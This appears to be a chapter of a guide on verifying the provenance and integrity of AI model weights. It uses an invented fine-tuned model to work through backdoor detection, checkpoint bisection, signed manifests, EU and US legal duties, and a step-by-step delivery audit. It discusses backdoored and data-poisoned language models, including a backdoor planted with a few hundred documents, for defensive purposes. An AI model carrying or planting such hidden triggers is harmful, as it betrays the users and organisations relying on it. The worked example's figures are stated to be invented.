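Nearly all this evidence comes from models that researchers or contest organizers backdoored on purpose. Matsuoka warns against treating such demonstrations as evidence that any particular released model is malicious. As of August 5, 2026, Matsuoka had found no public record of an attack in which a hidden trigger made widely used AI agents cause large-scale destruction.

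Since a clean scan proves little, the bank should also limit the damage a backdoor could do. Matsuoka notes that a model on a machine with no network connection can't send data out by itself, and that an agent without permission to change files can't delete them. These limits work whether or not anyone finds the trigger. They don't protect against harmful answers that people act on, such as flawed code that a programmer copies into the bank's website.

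### What the records are still good for

Provenance records become useful once someone suspects a backdoor.

Provenance records can help an investigator find a clean version of the model for comparison. If somebody planted the backdoor while the small company was fine-tuning Tern Claims, the investigator can compare that model with the original Tern. The records show which release of Tern to use, and its signed hashes confirm that the copy is intact. If the backdoor was already in Tern, a clean version can only come from the developer's earlier checkpoints, if the developer kept them.

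A developer who knows a backdoor's trigger can try it on checkpoints saved during training to find out when the backdoor appeared. If the backdoor persisted once learned, about ten tests are enough for 1,000 checkpoints, because each test rules out half of those that remain. The training records then show which data the model saw around that time. If the cause was a set of poisoned web pages, other developers can check their own records for the same pages.

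Because of the signature, Tern's developer can't plausibly deny having released these exact files unless a thief used its login, so customers know whom to ask for an explanation and a corrected version. The signature doesn't prove that the developer planted the backdoor, since an employee could have planted it or it could have come from a stranger's web page. Narrowing down the source requires internal records of who supplied the data and who could change the training code.

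Finally, attestations that name Tern as the parent, backed up by weight comparisons, help find the copies made from it. The owner of each copy should then test it with the known trigger and variations on it, because fine-tuning may have weakened the backdoor without removing it. A copy that passes may still have a backdoor that responds to a variation nobody tried, so it is safer to replace the copy with one made from a corrected Tern.

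## Taking delivery of a model in a purchase or takeover

Someone who downloads a model from a hub has to accept whatever records the publisher provides, but a buyer can ask for more before paying. A government can make records a condition of the contract, and a company that licenses private weights can insist on the right to test them. The insurer that takes over the maker of the invented model Tern Claims can also get the training data and code. The law entitles some buyers to documents as well, though fewer than they might expect.

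### What EU law requires developers to pass on

Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model, usually its developer, must give documentation to companies that plan to build the model into an AI system. The European Commission's *Article 53*, which reproduces the law as of July 27, 2026, says the documents must give these companies a good understanding of what the model can and can't do. The provider may still protect its trade secrets.

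The European Commission's *Annex XII* sets the minimum contents of a model's documentation, including its intended tasks, release date, methods of distribution, architecture, number of weights, licence, and the "type and provenance" of its training data. The annex doesn't require hashes, signatures or a list of who has held the weights. A developer could therefore meet the requirement with a document that matches a tampered copy as well as it matches the original.

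The legal meaning of "model" adds to the problem. The European Commission (2025) treats everything a developer does to a model after its main training run starts as part of the same model's life. So Tern 1.0 and Tern 1.1 could legally be one model, with one set of documents that the developer keeps up to date. A buyer who wants to know which files a test result refers to needs the result to include a hash of those files.

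Many open-weight models are exempt from this duty. To qualify, the developer must publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share the model. Licences that allow only research, or that charge companies above a certain size, don't qualify. The exemption also excludes models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Exempt developers still have to publish a summary of their training data and have a copyright policy.

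### When someone who changes a model becomes responsible for it

The small company trained Tern further, and it may owe the insurer documents of its own if that made it the provider of the modified model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a company that modifies someone else's model as the provider of the result only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough test, the modification must use more than a third of the computing used to train the original.

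Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of weights times the amount of data. Suppose Tern's developer trained it on 6 trillion tokens. The small company would exceed the threshold only if it trained the model on more than 2 trillion. It trained on 50 million tokens of insurance claims three times, for a total of 150 million, or 0.0025% of the original training. The volunteer who quantized Tern did no training.

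A company that does cross that threshold has to document only its own changes, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The guidelines aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the act authoritatively, but the Commission says it will base its enforcement on them. The Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2, 2026.

If Tern qualifies for the open-source exemption, nobody in the chain owes the insurer the Annex XII documents, because Tern's developer is exempt and the small company did too little training to count as a provider. Other duties may apply to the finished claims system, but they don't fill this gap in the model's history.

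The one-third rule reasonably spares small companies paperwork, but it is a poor guide to security because neither the PoisonGPT edit nor a backdoor planted with a few hundred documents would come near the threshold. A buyer who cares about such changes has to ask for records of every modification, however small.

### Buying for the US military

The US defence authorization act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025, has two sections on AI security. Section 1512 requires the Department of Defense to adopt a policy for protecting its AI systems, including against model tampering, attacks through model files and supply chain attacks. Section 1513 calls for a security framework for the department's AI suppliers. The framework covers risks such as data poisoning, tampering and theft, and its protections extend to model weights.

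Section 1513 lets the department impose the framework on suppliers by changing its procurement rules. Until it does, a supplier's duties depend mainly on its contract. A purchasing officer who wants a signed manifest should require one in the contract, along with the right to reject a delivery that doesn't match it.

### Bills of materials

A software bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the components in a program. When somebody finds a flaw in a component, a company can search its lists to see which of its programs contain that component. Two common formats now cover AI. CycloneDX added support for machine-learning models in 2023, with room for a model card, and SPDX added separate sets of fields for AI models and datasets in 2024. Both can record hashes, and a supplier can sign the list. The US cybersecurity agency CISA proposed in a 2025 draft that every software bill of materials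 include a hash for each component.

For Tern Claims, the list would name the weight files, the parent model, the training data and the software. The insurer can check some of these entries better than others.

| Entry | What the insurer can check |
|---|---|
| Weight files, with their hashes | Whether the files it received are the ones listed |
| Parent model: Tern 1.0, hash 9b3f | Whether the weights are related to Tern's |
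| Training data: insurance claims 2025, hash c871 | Whether a dataset it receives is the one listed, but not whether the company trained on it |
| Accuracy on a test | Whether it gets a similar score |
| No other training data | Very little, unless it can repeat the training |

The last row is the hardest because nothing in a list, even a signed one, can prove that it is complete. Many lists will also be incomplete by accident. A program that fills one in from a model's Hugging Face page can copy only what the publisher entered, which is often very little.

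Bills of materials would still help in a recall. If Tern's developer found a backdoor in it, the insurer could search the bills for Tern's hash, 9b3f, and find Tern Claims, even though Tern Claims has a different hash.

### NVIDIA's purchase of Hugging Face

On September 3, 2026, NVIDIA announced an agreement to buy Hugging Face, the largest model hub, for about $12.9 billion. Shareholders would get about $11.9 billion, and employees would get up to $1 billion in shares meant to keep them at the company, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026). As of December 4, the companies still expected to complete the deal in the first half of 2027, if regulators allow it.

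The US Justice Department is asking whether buying Hugging Face would give NVIDIA control of a basic distribution point for AI, and whether NVIDIA could use the hub to hurt rivals. Stan (2026), in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*, attributes this to two unnamed people who spoke to Reuters. NVIDIA publishes more than 500 models on the hub, so it would own the site that stores its competitors' models alongside its own.

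NVIDIA's filing with the US securities regulator makes three promises about the Hugging Face hub, according to Inside the Suits' *NVIDIA buys Hugging Face* (2026), a page that tracks the company's promises: the hub will stay open to everyone, users will choose which models to upload and download, and other chipmakers will have support. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, NVIDIA's chief executive, Huang (2026), also promises that nobody will need the company's hardware to use the hub, but this isn't in the filing. Huang's announcement doesn't mention accounts, signing identities or logs.

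Developers would presumably keep their accounts, and their own signatures would remain valid. The bank can check a signature by release@tern.example in the same way no matter who owns the hub. But a label that the hub itself applies, such as a "verified" mark on a commit, depends on whoever runs the site when someone looks at it.

The hub's logs of uploads, logins and downloads are the records most at risk, because a new owner could delete old ones or lose them in a move to other servers. The logs also have commercial value. Techzine points out that knowing who uses which models would help NVIDIA decide the direction of its products.

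Users who depend on a model can save its files, hashes and change history before the deal closes. noze's *NVIDIA acquires Hugging Face* gives similar advice and adds that Hugging Face's download library contacts huggingface.co unless the user changes one setting to point it to a mirror. It also notes that a mirror with only the weight files would lack the model card, which often has the instructions for running the model.

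### Taking over a publisher's name

A company that buys a model publisher also acquires the publisher's hub account and web domain. The buyer should keep both, even if it never uses them again, so that no stranger can register the names and pose as the publisher.

A signature is tied to the small company's address, which the insurer controls after the takeover, so the insurer could then sign anything in the company's name. Before the takeover closes, the sellers should therefore sign every statement they are responsible for. The public log helps both sides because it dates each signature.

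The insurer can then publish a notice, signed by both the old address and a new one, that gives the date from which only the new address is valid. Customers should reject anything the old address signs after that date. This works less well if the small company used a long-lived key without a log, because a former employee with a copy of the key could backdate a signature. In that case, the insurer should publish a list of the genuine releases, sign the list with a new key, and tell customers to trust nothing else signed with the old key.

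Once the insurer owns the small company, suing it for a false statement would mean suing itself. The former owners therefore have to make the promises about the model in the purchase contract, and the insurer might hold back part of the price until the tests are finished.

### A delivery, step by step

All figures and dates below are invented. Tern Claims has 8 billion weights, stored at two bytes each. On March 16, 2026, two days after fine-tuning ended, the small company hashed the release's eight files and signed the manifest with Sigstore. The manifest's own hash is 5e20. The purchase contract gives this hash and the expected signing address, so the insurer doesn't have to take either from the drive it receives.

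In October the small company encrypts the files on a drive, seals the drive in a bag and gives it to a courier. As with court evidence, each person who hands over or receives the bag signs for it. The seal and the encryption mainly protect the secrecy of the weights, because hashes can't detect copying along the way.

The insurer checks the signature on the manifest, which supports the claim about origin. It then hashes the files, which takes a few minutes at most.

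| File | Size | Manifest | On arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, part 1 | 4.9 GB | 31aa | 31aa |
| Weights, part 2 | 4.9 GB | e07d | e07d |
| Weights, part 3 | 4.9 GB | 4c19 | 4c19 |
| Weights, part 4 | 1.3 GB | b852 | b852 |
| Configuration | 2 KB | 0f6e | 0f6e |
| Text-generation settings | 1 KB | a3d7 | a3d7 |
| Tokenizer | 17 MB | 92c4 | 92c4 |
| Chat template | 6 KB | 77b2 | 1c9e |

The chat template doesn't match, so the insurer sets it aside without running it and asks for an explanation. The insurer also signs a receipt that lists all eight results, so neither side can later dispute what arrived.

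The small company says that an engineer added a line to the template in June telling the model to keep its answers short, and that somebody copied the current folder to the drive instead of the March release. This is plausible, and the insurer can read the template to check that nothing else looks odd. But the seller's test results refer to release 5e20, which has the old template, so accepting the new one would leave the insurer with a combination of files that nobody had tested. The small company finds and sends the March template. Its hash is 77b2, so all eight files now match, which establishes integrity. If the insurer wants shorter answers, it can add the line later and sign the result as its own version.

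Next, the insurer checks what the model was derived from. It downloads Tern 1.0, verifies the developer's signature and compares the order of the hidden units in the two models. The p-value is below 10⁻³⁰⁰, while an unrelated model of the same shape gives 0.41, so Tern Claims is clearly related to Tern. The test can't show whether the small company started from Tern itself or from somebody else's fine-tuned copy.

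The insurer can check further than an ordinary buyer because it is also getting the data and the training program. Fine-tuning on 150 million tokens takes little enough compute to repeat, so the insurer does it twice, starting from Tern 1.0. The results won't be identical, so the insurer measures the difference between each pair of models as a percentage of the distance between Tern and Tern Claims. The two repeats are 6% apart. The delivered model is 6% from one and 7% from the other, so it is about as close to the repeats as they are to each other. This is good evidence that the small company used the declared parent and data, although a deliberate edit small enough to fall within the 6% could go undetected.

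That leaves behaviour. The small company reported that Tern Claims handled 912 of 1,000 test claims correctly. The insurer runs the same test and gets 905. To see whether the difference matters, it looks only at the claims where the two runs disagree. The model was right only in the seller's run on 21 of them and only in the insurer's run on 14:

z = (21 − 14) / √(21 + 14) = 1.18

Chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about one time in four, so the insurer has no reason to doubt the seller's figure.

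The figure could still be misleading if the small company had trained the model on the test claims, because the insurer would then get the same inflated score. The insurer therefore also tests the model on 500 of its own past claims, which the small company has never seen. Tern Claims handles 431 correctly, or 86.2%, 4.3 percentage points below its score on the seller's test. A gap this large would occur by chance only about one time in 60.

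Either the seller's test was in the training data or the insurer's claims are harder. To find out which, the insurer runs both tests on the original Tern, which was never trained on the small company's data.

| Model | Seller's 1,000 claims | Insurer's 500 claims | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tern Claims | 90.5% | 86.2% | 4.3 points |
| Tern | 70.4% | 65.8% | 4.6 points |

Tern's score drops by about as much, so the insurer's claims are probably just harder. The insurer should use 86.2% for planning. These tests provide little evidence about hidden triggers, and a clean backdoor scan wouldn't rule them out either, so the insurer lets the model recommend payments but not make them.

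The custody log then looks like this:

| Date | Entry | Signed by | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 16 | Manifest 5e20 signed for eight files | Small company | Origin |
| October 5 | Encrypted drive sealed and handed over | Small company, courier | None; protects secrecy |
| October 6 | Seal intact; seven files match, template 1c9e set aside | Courier, insurer | Integrity of seven files |
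| October 7 | Template 77b2 received; all eight files match | Small company, insurer | Integrity |
| October 8 | Weights related to Tern 1.0, hash 9b3f | Insurer | Derivation |
| October 11 | Two repeats of the fine-tuning, 6% and 7% away | Insurer | Derivation |
| October 12 | 905 of 1,000 and 431 of 500 claims correct | Insurer | Behaviour |
| October 13 | Release 5e20 accepted | Small company, insurer | Origin |
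| October 14 | Takeover closes; signing address passes to the insurer | Former owners, insurer | None; dates the change of control |

The former owners should keep a signed copy of this log, because they may need to prove what they delivered if the model later causes problems. From October 14, the insurer controls the files, the signing address and the small company's own records.
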